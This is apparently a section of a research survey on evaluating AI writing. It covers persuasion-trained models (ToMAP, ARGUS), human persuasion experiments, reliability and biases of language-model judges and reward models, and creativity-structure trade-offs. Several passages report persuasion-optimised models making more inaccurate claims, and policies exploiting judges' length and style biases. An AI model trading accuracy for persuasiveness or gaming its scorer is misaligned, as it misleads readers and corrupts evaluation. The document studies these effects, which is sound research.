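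If the persuadee partly disagrees with keeping the library open (1) and partly agrees with closing it (3), $S$ is 0.25. An argument that moves the first rating to neutral (2) raises $S$ to 0.375 and scores 0.125/0.75, or about 0.17. The same increase from 0.75 to 0.875 would score 0.5, because Han and colleagues consider it harder to strengthen agreement that is already high.

The other rewards and penalties control the form of the text, and each has a weight of 0.1 in the total:

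- The format reward is for keeping a private plan separate from the argument that the persuadee reads. A related reward gives 0.25 for each of four required markers that appears exactly once.
- The repetition penalty applies when more than 10% of an argument's eight-token sequences repeat earlier turns. It equals the excess, so a 12% overlap costs 0.02 before weighting.
- The length penalty applies above 200 tokens. For an argument of $l$ tokens, it is

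$$r_{\text{length}} = \max\left(-0.5,\; \min\left(0,\; -\frac{l-200}{200}\right)\right)$$

A 260-token argument scores −60/200, or −0.3. A 320-token argument would score −0.6, but the cap makes it −0.5. After weighting, these become −0.03 and −0.05.

The penalties are small compared with the persuasion reward. Moving the persuadee by one step on one rating adds at least 0.125 to the reward, two and a half times the maximum length penalty, and the length penalty stops increasing beyond 300 tokens. The trained persuaders' arguments nevertheless stayed similar in length, perhaps because the persuaders were also prompted to use no more than 200 tokens. The repetition penalty is even smaller. Without ToMAP's additions, overlap between turns reached 12%, which lowers the reward by only 0.002 after weighting.

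Before the persuader writes, ToMAP shows it a list of objections that the persuadee might hold and a small classifier's predictions of how strongly the persuadee holds each one. Repetition increased late in training with reinforcement learning alone, but not when the persuader also had this information. Both versions had the same repetition penalty, so the variety probably came from having more objections to answer.

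The table shows how far a Qwen-based persuader moved three persuadees, in percentage points of agreement, averaged over three collections of topics:

| Persuadee | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, used in training | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

ToMAP more than doubled the persuader's effect on the model it had trained against but barely changed its effect on Phi-4. Reinforcement learning alone made the persuader worse against Phi-4 than it had been before training. A Llama-based ToMAP persuader improved much more against Phi-4, from 19.2 to 30.4. Some of the learning therefore transfers, but a suite that tested only the training persuadee would overstate the gains.

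Han and colleagues also asked people to read 100 conversations and infer the persuadee model's final opinion. The readers' answers matched the model's stated opinion 78% of the time, but this doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the readers.

### ARGUS: planning an essay for a reader

ARGUS divides the writing into a series of prompts and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It first analyses the proposition, searching the web if it needs background. It then describes the likely reader, including their beliefs, values and emotional concerns. It uses this description to plan two to four subtopics, each with a main means of persuasion (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), an expected objection and, where necessary, its own web search. A writer prompt turns the plan into prose. An evaluator scores the draft, and the system revises the draft to improve its weakest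 qualities.

In one of Hu's examples, the task was to support the statement "Autonomous cars have safety algorithms." According to the description of the reader, they would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the plan put a definition before the evidence. The essay then discussed automatic braking and other features that a reader could test.

Hu compared ARGUS with four simpler methods on ChangeMyView, iDebate and ExplaGraphs, a dataset that supplies statements to support. GPT-5.4 judged essays in pairs, in both orders. ARGUS won the largest share of comparisons on every dataset with each of three underlying models. With GPT-5-mini, the results were:

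| Dataset | ARGUS win rate | Best rival's win rate | ARGUS persuasiveness, out of 5 | Best rival's persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 58.3% | 25.8% | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| ExplaGraphs | 58.3% | 17.5% | 4.26 | 4.29 |
| iDebate | 82.5% | 22.5% | 4.19 | 4.21 |

On iDebate, ARGUS won most of its comparisons even though it scored slightly lower on persuasiveness than a method that just plans and then writes. When GPT-5.4 instead played a sceptical reader and rated how much each essay changed its opinion, ARGUS led the best rival on iDebate by only 8.29 to 8.22 out of 10. The judge may have preferred ARGUS's essays for something other than persuasion, so a high win rate doesn't by itself show that the essays changed opinions much.

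The evaluator inside ARGUS also scores drafts on persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy, the same qualities the final judge scored separately. Removing the revision stage lowered the results more than removing any other part. Revision may improve the essays, but some of the gain could come from fitting them to what language models score highly.

In a small human evaluation, three students ranked essays on 30 propositions, and ARGUS had the best average rank and the most first places. Their rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.242 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). In their comments, the students gave more weight to storytelling and natural prose than the language-model judge did. Hu warns that people may call an essay persuasive because they already agree with it. The automatic tests used only 30 inputs per dataset, so small differences between methods aren't reliable.

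### Persuasiveness, soundness and truth

An argument is sound if its premises are true and justify its conclusion. It is persuasive if it convinces its audience, which it can do even when its premises are false or don't justify its conclusion.

For example, an essay in favour of closing the library might argue that nobody will miss it because visits have fallen by a third. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since two thirds of the visits still take place. Another essay might persuade half the town by falsely claiming that there is a secret plan to turn the building into a casino. A third might make the true and relevant point that the roof repairs would cost more than four years of the savings from closure, but fail to persuade most readers.

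One overall rating can't separate these cases. Judgements of cogency come closest to measuring soundness, and fact checks measure the truth of individual statements. Measuring persuasion requires people whose opinions could change.

### Measured changes in belief and behaviour

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes in people's opinions across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral subject.

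| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points above the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 12.9 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that the lead came from the amount of information, although the experiment changed length and speed together. The result is a reason for a suite to limit essay length, so that a policy can't gain simply by adding claims.

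A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A donation is stronger evidence than a rating because it costs the participant money, though not much. But it can't replace the attitude measure, because effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated in earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

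Most of the change had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and made a new choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that choice.

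These figures are probably too high for essays, because an essay can't respond to its reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 200-word messages with conversations. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than its written message, so the message's own effect was about 7 points.

Measuring such effects is expensive. In the 2026 study, roughly 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders gave estimates accurate to within about 1.5 points, and two versions of a policy could easily differ by less than that. A practical approach is to use a language-model judge during development and measure opinion change only for the final policy and its baseline. Hu leaves open whether simulated changes of opinion match those of real people, so the judge and the participants may not agree.

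### Why rewarding persuasion can cost accuracy

None of ToMAP's rewards depends on whether the persuader's claims are true, so a false claim that moves the persuadee earns the same reward as a true one. The prompt tells the persuader not to include unverified information, but training doesn't check whether it complies.

The 2025 experiments, which involved 76,977 people and 19 language models, show how optimising for persuasion can affect accuracy. A search-enabled model checked the facts. In one experiment, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not clearly increase persuasion.

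Prompts had larger effects. Asking a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

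The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model is more persuasive when it makes many claims, but it soon runs out of facts it knows well. Readers can't be relied on to notice the false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

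A suite therefore needs a separate score for accuracy. The fact-checking model in the 2025 study rated claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a check could catch the invented casino, but it would pass the claim that visits fell by a third, even in an essay that omits that Saturday opening ended or draws the wrong conclusion from the fall.

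Two-sided prompts can expose some of these problems. The policy writes one essay for closing the library and another against it, using the same report as its source. If the policy writes that visits fell in one essay and that they rose over the same period in the other, at least one essay is wrong. If only the essay against closure mentions Saturday opening, a reader can see what the other left out. The comparison won't catch an error that both essays share, and a weaker essay on one side doesn't always indicate a flaw in the policy. Hu found that ARGUS failed most sharply when the assigned stance contradicted the evidence, because revising an essay can't add support that doesn't exist.

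### An early study of essays written with models

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied what happens when many people write arguments with the same model. They hired 38 writers for essays of about 300 words on ten questions from a New York Times series for students, such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different questions: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations and then accept, edit or ignore them. The study collected 100 essays for each condition.

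Both models contributed about a third of the text, and writers accepted about 70% of each model's suggestions. The researchers then used another model to reduce every essay to a list of key points, and measured how much wording each list shared with the others on the same question.

| Condition | Average similarity of key points | Distinct key points, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 0.154 | 79.2% |
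| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 77.9% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 73.8% |

The shares in the last column depend on how similar two points must be to count as one, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every setting the researchers tried. InstructGPT differed statistically significantly from both other conditions, while GPT-3 didn't differ significantly from writing alone. The text that people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the loss of variety came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions.

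The effects were small, and both models are now very old and may have differed in more than their training on feedback. Counting distinct key points is still useful for measuring functional diversity in a current policy's essays. Ten essays against closing the library might all beat the baseline while relying on the same point, that a library van has no desks.

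## Language-model judges and reward models as scorers

A team that tests several versions of a policy on three tasks soon has more texts than people can read. It can pass most of the grading to a language-model judge or a reward model, but both agree with human readers better on some kinds of writing than on others. The suite therefore has to test these scorers as well as the policies.

### Setting up a judge

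A judge can read one text and give it a number, for example from 1 to 5 (absolute scoring), or read two texts and pick the better one (pairwise scoring). Absolute scoring takes fewer judgements when there are many systems. Ten systems need ten scores per prompt, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Language-model judges' absolute scores tend to cluster at the top of the scale. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B rate 200 short stories, half by people and half by five recent models, on 11 qualities. On six of the qualities, including originality and overall creativity, every model-written story received 5 out of 5. With scores like these, a researcher can't tell whether an alignment method improved anything. The instructions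 may have contributed, since they defined 5 as clear evidence of a quality, which a competent story can provide without being outstanding.

The judge also needs criteria. Using a fixed rubric for every story makes scores comparable across prompts. Criteria written for each prompt, as in WritingBench, can cover details such as whether the caretaker narrates the library story, but a model that writes the criteria may add requirements the user never stated.

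Scores for different criteria can influence one another. When Tutone and colleagues asked for all 11 scores in one reply, the scores tended to rise and fall together, so a fluent but unoriginal story could get a high mark for originality. They switched to requesting each score separately.

The wording of the prompt matters too. For *LitBench*, a benchmark of Reddit stories, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) wrote six prompts and tested them on 500 pairs from outside the test set. They kept the most accurate prompt for each family of models to make the comparison between judges fair.

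In pairwise scoring, the order of the texts can affect the result. Suppose $d$ is the judge's estimate of how much better the first text is, and $\delta$ is a bonus for coming first:

$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \sigma(d + \delta)$$

If $\delta = 1$ and the texts are equally good, the judge picks the first 73% of the time. Running both orders and averaging the results, as Fein and colleagues did, brings this back to 50% but slightly understates real differences. With $d = 0.5$, an unbiased judge would choose the better text 62% of the time, but the averaged figure is 60%. The share of verdicts that change with the order is also worth reporting, because position decided those comparisons.

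Averaging several scores for the same text reduces random variation. If a judge's scores for one text have a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean of three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.35. But it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Tutone and colleagues repeated every rating three times, and the model-written stories still had perfect scores.

Only a comparison with people can reveal such errors, and even a perfect judge wouldn't match them every time. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs. Suppose each reader independently picks the majority's favourite with probability $a$. Two readers then agree with probability

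$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match a single reader only 84% of the time. A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without a figure for how often readers agree with each other.

### Bias towards length

Readers often prefer longer texts, sometimes with good reason, and scorers trained on their choices learn the same preference. In Fein and colleagues' Reddit data, the longer story had more upvotes in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this step reached only 70% accuracy on the balanced test set and chose the longer story in most pairs.

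Length bias may also explain why human and automatic evaluations of trained policies can differ. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model against four rewards. One came from PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter scorer that compares an answer with a reference answer, and another came from a general reward model 20 times larger. GPT-4 rated the policies trained on these two rewards almost the same, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for the original model.

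Human evaluation showed that the policy trained with the larger reward model wrote long, wordy answers, which Li and colleagues think inflated its GPT-4 score. GPT-4's instructions listed conciseness among the qualities to consider, so if they are right, naming a quality in the prompt isn't enough to ensure that GPT-4 scores it properly.

Although the averages were similar, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored higher on questions that call for simple explanations (4.29 to 4.09), while the PrefBERT policy scored higher on LongForm, a set of instructions based on existing documents (3.54 to 3.37). A third policy, trained to maximise ROUGE-L, scored 3.37 overall, below the model it started from.

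### A preference for machine-written prose

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five sets of comparisons into the Writing Quality Benchmark. One set, Synthetic Mirror, pairs human writing with model-written text and labels the human version as better. GPT-4o chose the human version in only 7.5% of these pairs. Showing it five examples of correct choices raised its average agreement with the labels across all five sets from 40.9% to 54.3%, and more examples didn't help.

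*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from StoryRMB, its benchmark for testing scorers on stories. Existing scorers did much worse when the correct choice was a human-written story than when models had written all the options.

Both tests assume that the human text is better. Tutone and colleagues avoided that assumption by asking readers to rate both groups of stories without knowing who wrote them. The readers gave similar creativity ratings to the human-written (3.16) and model-written stories (3.27), and preferred the model-written ones on authenticity and elaboration. The Llama judge rated the model-written stories higher on all 11 qualities. Llama wrote none of them, so its preference seems to cover machine-written prose in general, not just its own. It could therefore give stories lower scores when an alignment method makes them sound less like typical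 model output.

The judge's creativity ratings also seem to measure something different from the readers'. Readers' ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration (the amount of detail and development). On human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge and the readers was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

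These correlations probably understate how well a judge can do. Each story had about two human ratings, so the averages were noisy. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human-written stories were machine translations. The study also tested only one judge, an older open model.

Simpler statistics were no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings.

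### Pairs without obvious errors

A scorer can do well on many comparisons by detecting that one text contains mistakes or doesn't follow the prompt. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) designed WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness*, to remove such clues. They collected responses from 20 models to writing prompts in 51 categories and discarded about 15% for serious language errors, factual problems or failure to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too different.

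The resulting dataset has 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Four sequence reward models, which output a score directly, agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen zero-shot judges, which had no examples or special training for the task, averaged 53.9%. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%.

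That last figure is for one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, while the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so reasoning alone can't explain its success. Among the judges, OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no explicit reasoning step, scored 68.7%. In LitBench, training a reward model to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%.

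RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, which is well above chance, although Ying and colleagues describe the sequence models as no better than chance. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error at 50% is 1.4 percentage points. Two of the four sequence models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error. The length matching also seems loose, since the lengths of the preferred English responses varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

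The judges' accuracy varied by genre, and the pattern depended on the language. These are simple averages of the reported scores for the 14 judges:

| Genre | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents, including argumentative essays | 61.7% | 46.5% |
| Promotion and communication, including speeches and debate scripts | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| Fiction | 53.2% | 65.7% |
| Plays and scripts | 32.4% | 62.3% |

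In English, the judges did better on functional documents than on fiction, but in Chinese they did much worse. A judge's accuracy on English fiction would therefore be weak evidence of how well it grades Chinese fiction, let alone essays.

Some of the extreme results depend on very few pairs. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the set has only 11 pairs. The reported range of 18.2% to 81.8% would then run from two correct answers to nine. There appear to be 23 English scripts, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them. All the judges saw the same pairs, so the low scores could come from a shared disagreement with the annotators about a few scripts.

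### Who decides which text is better

LitBench, by Fein and colleagues, tests scorers on pairs of stories labelled by Reddit upvotes. Both stories in a pair have at least ten upvotes, and the one with more must have been posted later, so it can't have won just by being visible for longer. The benchmark has 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of test pairs, and the best trained reward models agreed on 78%.

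They also tested a trained reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 online workers compared the reward model's highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked one. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time, only slightly more often than chance, even though choosing between the top and bottom of 64 stories should be easier than choosing between two at random. A reward model that agrees with votes on human-written stories may not agree as well with readers on stories by language models.

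StoryRMB has 1,133 questions, each with one preferred story and three others, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Four language models first ranked the stories. If their rankings were similar enough, a majority vote decided the order and people checked it; otherwise, people ranked the stories themselves. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing scorer, at 66.3%. StoryReward, which Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs, reached 75.0%.

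Choosing from four stories is harder than choosing from two. Suppose the preferred story has weight $w$ and each of the others has weight 1, as in a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry model. Then

$$\frac{w}{w+3} = 0.663$$

gives $w \approx 5.9$, which corresponds to winning about 86% of pairwise comparisons. By this estimate, GPT-4o did better on StoryRMB than any untrained judge did on LitBench. That may be partly because language models proposed many of the answers, and people who check a proposed answer may accept one that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

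Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their Writing Quality Reward Model using 1,000 model-written paragraphs and professionally edited versions of them, each scored from 1 to 10 for quality. The reward model averaged 74.3% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, where experts labelled four of the five sets.

The reward model's score of 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror raises its average across the five sets, but a commercial AI-text detector scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so a scorer can do well on it by recognising machine-written text without judging quality. Over the other four sets, the reward model averages about 68% and the detector about 56%. The reward model also scored 67.3% on pairs in which both texts were human-written, so it has learned something besides detection.

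Nine professional writers also ranked three versions of each of 100 texts: a language model's draft, a randomly chosen edit of it, and the version that the reward model scored highest of 20 versions. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, at 1.58, followed by the random edit at 2.09 and the draft at 2.26. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons overall and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. A team could use the gap between scores to decide which pairs most need human readers.

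| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Chance | Best untrained judge | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit votes | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| StoryRMB | Language models and human checkers | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark | Mostly experts | 50% | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

All the judges in this table date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Better judgement also doesn't fully explain the gap between judges and reward models. On the first three benchmarks, the best reward model came from the researchers who built the benchmark, and on LitBench that model was trained on the same kind of data as the test.

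### Outputs with a known order

WEval needs no preference labels. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, start with a writing prompt that has five requirements on content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full prompt, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements randomly removed. The scorer ranks the five answers against the full prompt, and the correct order is from fewest missing requirements to most.

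For example, the library prompt might ask for a 300-word story, told in the first person and set on the closing day, that includes a letter and ends with a question. An answer to the full prompt should meet more of these requirements than an answer to one that asks only for 300 words.

Five answers form ten pairs. The main measure is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by ten. A value of $\tau$ therefore means that $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs are in the right order.

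| Scorer | $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order | Whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.754 | 88% | 32.9% |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 0.806 | 90% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 0.854 | 93% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 0.936 | 97% | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' reward model | 0.946 | 97% | 78.0% |
| People | 0.957 | 98% | 79.4% |

Even the weakest scorer here ranked 88% of pairs correctly, well above the results on WritingPreferenceBench. The two tests used mostly different scorers, but the contrast suggests that checking requirements is much easier for such scorers than judging creative quality.

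WEval ranks answers only by the number of requirements in their prompts. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote a dull story for the full prompt and a moving one for the prompt without the letter requirement, the dull story would still rank first. All requirements count equally, although a reader might care far more about the word limit than about the final question. An answer can also meet a removed requirement by accident, for example by ending with a question. The ranking doesn't measure whether a plot is original, a summary is faithful or a reason supports its claim.

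WEval may still help a team choose a reward for training. Ren and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each of three scorers, and the resulting WritingBench scores (64.4, 62.1 and 61.2) followed the scorers' order on WEval. This is limited evidence, because it covers only three scorers and WritingBench also rewards following detailed requirements. The order of the weaker scorers also changed somewhat with the model that wrote the answers, as the Skywork model overtook Writing-Critic-7B when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-R1.

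Edits can also produce versions of a text with a known order of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid the experts' edits to each paragraph, about eight on average, then restored them one at a time. Their reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 with each restored edit. This method tests quality of style more directly than WEval does, but only for improvements that those editors would make.

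### Scorers on unfamiliar writing

High accuracy on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another:

| Reward model | Accuracy on a familiar kind of test | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues' best model | 78% on LitBench | 53% on the Writing Quality Benchmark |
| Writing Quality Reward Model | 72.6% on edited paragraphs | 51.0% on crowd comparisons of chatbot answers, 24.0% on StoryRMB |
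| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% on RewardBench, a general benchmark | 60.5% on the Writing Quality Benchmark, 31.0% on StoryRMB |

The Writing Quality Reward Model did no better than chance (25%) on StoryRMB. Some of these drops could reflect a difference in standards rather than a failure to generalise, since Reddit voters, editors and language models may judge writing differently. Either way, the reward model would be a poor substitute for the new readers.

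All these tests move between kinds of prose that people judge for overall quality. None of the studies tests a scorer specifically on summaries, and WritingPreferenceBench includes argumentative essays only as one of 11 types of functional document. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement figures for ROUGE on summaries don't cover language-model judges. For arguments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model's fact checks with those of professionals, which doesn't measure how well a model judges reasoning or persuasiveness.

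These figures don't show whether scorers are more reliable on stories, summaries or arguments. To find out, a team could take 200 pairs from each task, have the same judge compare each pair in both orders, and collect three readers' choices for each pair. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 60% on one task from 78% on another, but not 73% from 78%.

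### Separate scorers for training and evaluation

A judge's score is $s = q + b$, where $q$ is the text's real quality and $b$ is the judge's error. Training on $s$ favours texts that are good and texts that the judge overrates. If the same judge then scores the result, increases in $q$ and $b$ both appear as improvement.

Suppose quality and error vary independently among a policy's stories, each with a standard deviation of one point and a normal distribution. The team samples 16 stories and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected gain over an average story depends on who measures it:

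| Measured by | Expected gain, in points |
|---|---|
| The judge that chose the story | 2.5 |
| A second judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's | 2.0 |
| True quality | 1.25 |

Half of the first judge's measured gain is error. A second judge with independent errors would measure a gain of 1.25 points on average, but if both judges give higher scores to longer or machine-written prose, their errors aren't independent. Using a judge from another company is still better than reusing the training judge, and would have been a useful check on the gains that Wu and colleagues reported on WritingBench.

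A human sample can correct for the errors that both judges share. Let $J_{\text{all}}$ be the second judge's win rate for the new policy on all the test prompts, and let $J_{\text{sample}}$ and $H_{\text{sample}}$ be the judge's and the readers' win rates on a random sample of those prompts. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{w} = J_{\text{all}} + \left(H_{\text{sample}} - J_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

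If the judge gives a win rate of 62% on 1,000 prompts and 61% on a sample of 200 of them, while readers give 54% on that sample, the judge's rate is 7 points too high on the sample. Subtracting those 7 points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 55%. The sample has to be random, because choosing only the close cases would distort the correction.

For two closely matched systems, this estimate is more precise than the 200 human judgements alone only if the judge agrees with readers on more than 75% of pairs. The best untrained judge on LitBench agreed with Reddit votes on 73%, which would make the corrected estimate slightly less precise than the human sample. A trained reward model that agreed on 78% would reduce the standard error by only about 5%.

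## Trade-offs between creativity, information density and structure

An alignment method can improve results on one task and worsen them on another, even when every task is scored accurately. For example, it may improve the library stories but add padding to the summaries. Only some of these conflicts can be fixed, so a team needs to know what causes each one.

A conflict between two goals is logical if no text or set of texts could fully meet both. It comes from training if such texts exist but the policy has learned to write something else. It comes from measurement if the texts meet both goals but receive lower scores anyway. A conflict can have more than one of these causes.

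Goals such as creativity and information density can logically conflict only in responses to the same prompt. A story and a summary answer different prompts, so one policy could invent freely in the story and keep to the source in the summary. If training on stories makes summaries worse, the cause is the training rather than a logical conflict between the two tasks.

### Creativity and structure

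Every requirement rules out some stories. If the library prompt requires the council to back down, the policy can't vary the ending, so a diversity score that counts endings has to fall. This conflict between requirements and diversity is logically unavoidable but usually small, since a fixed form still allows a huge number of different stories.

Requirements also affect how well a story holds together, especially when they arrive late. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) built 160 short-story tasks in six genres, each with a premise and requirements such as a viewpoint, an exact phrase or an ending. Six open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters did every task twice, once with all the requirements in the first prompt and once with them spread over five to nine turns. Language-model judges, mainly Claude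 Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, scored the final stories without being told which version they had. Three readers also rated 50 of the 960 story pairs.

| Measure | Scored by | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, 0 to 1 | Language models | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Structure, 1 to 5 | Language models | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Structure, 1 to 5 | Readers | 3.51 | 2.99 |
| Originality, 1 to 5 | Language models | 2.45 | 2.53 |
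| Originality, 1 to 5 | Readers | 3.26 | 3.07 |

Giving instructions in stages clearly damaged structure, and missed requirements don't explain all of the damage. In 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements, the judges still gave the story written from the full list 0.24 points more for structure. Singh and colleagues suggest that models patch each new requirement into the existing story instead of replanning it. In one task, an android maintenance worker on a spaceship believes she is the last human alive. The requirement to reveal that she isn't human, and that a broken memory chip explains her belief, comes only in the fifth instruction. A model given the instructions in stages therefore has to fit clues to this reveal into an existing draft instead of planning them from the start.

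In the same 180 pairs, the judges rated the staged stories 0.36 points higher for originality. The readers, across their 50 pairs, instead rated the stories written from the full list slightly higher, by 0.19 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.38. The readers barely agreed with each other about originality (0.036, where 0 is chance). The apparent trade of structure for originality may therefore be a product of measurement.

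Structure in the prompt can affect creativity too. Most chat systems wrap each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five open models the same requests with and without this template. The nine tasks included story completion, commonsense questions and open requests for a news item, a travel destination or a book. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's completions from 0.19 to 0.38.

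Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain "user" and "assistant" labels, recovered only part of the variety. Asking for diversity inside the template barely increased the variety of stories. On Reddit premises, it raised one model's average distance from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the plain request.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to see whether its output could become more varied without the model getting worse at following instructions. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions that a program can check.

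| Template in training | Template in use | Distance between stories | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Yes | No | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| No | No | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Removing the template only when the model was used made the stories more varied but nearly halved the IFEval score. A copy trained without the template kept most of the extra variety and followed instructions as well as the copy trained and used with it. It was also more varied than that copy on eight of the nine tasks. The conflict between variety and instruction-following therefore comes from training, specifically from a mismatch between training and use. However, Yun and colleagues didn't check the quality of the stories, and some of the extra variety could come from outputs that stray from the request.

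### The dispute over diversity and quality

The usual finding, from Kirk and colleagues in 2023 among others, is that preference training makes outputs better but more alike. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* challenges the way such studies count diversity, because very different outputs are of little use if most of them are bad. Its measure for two stories $a$ and $b$ is

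$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

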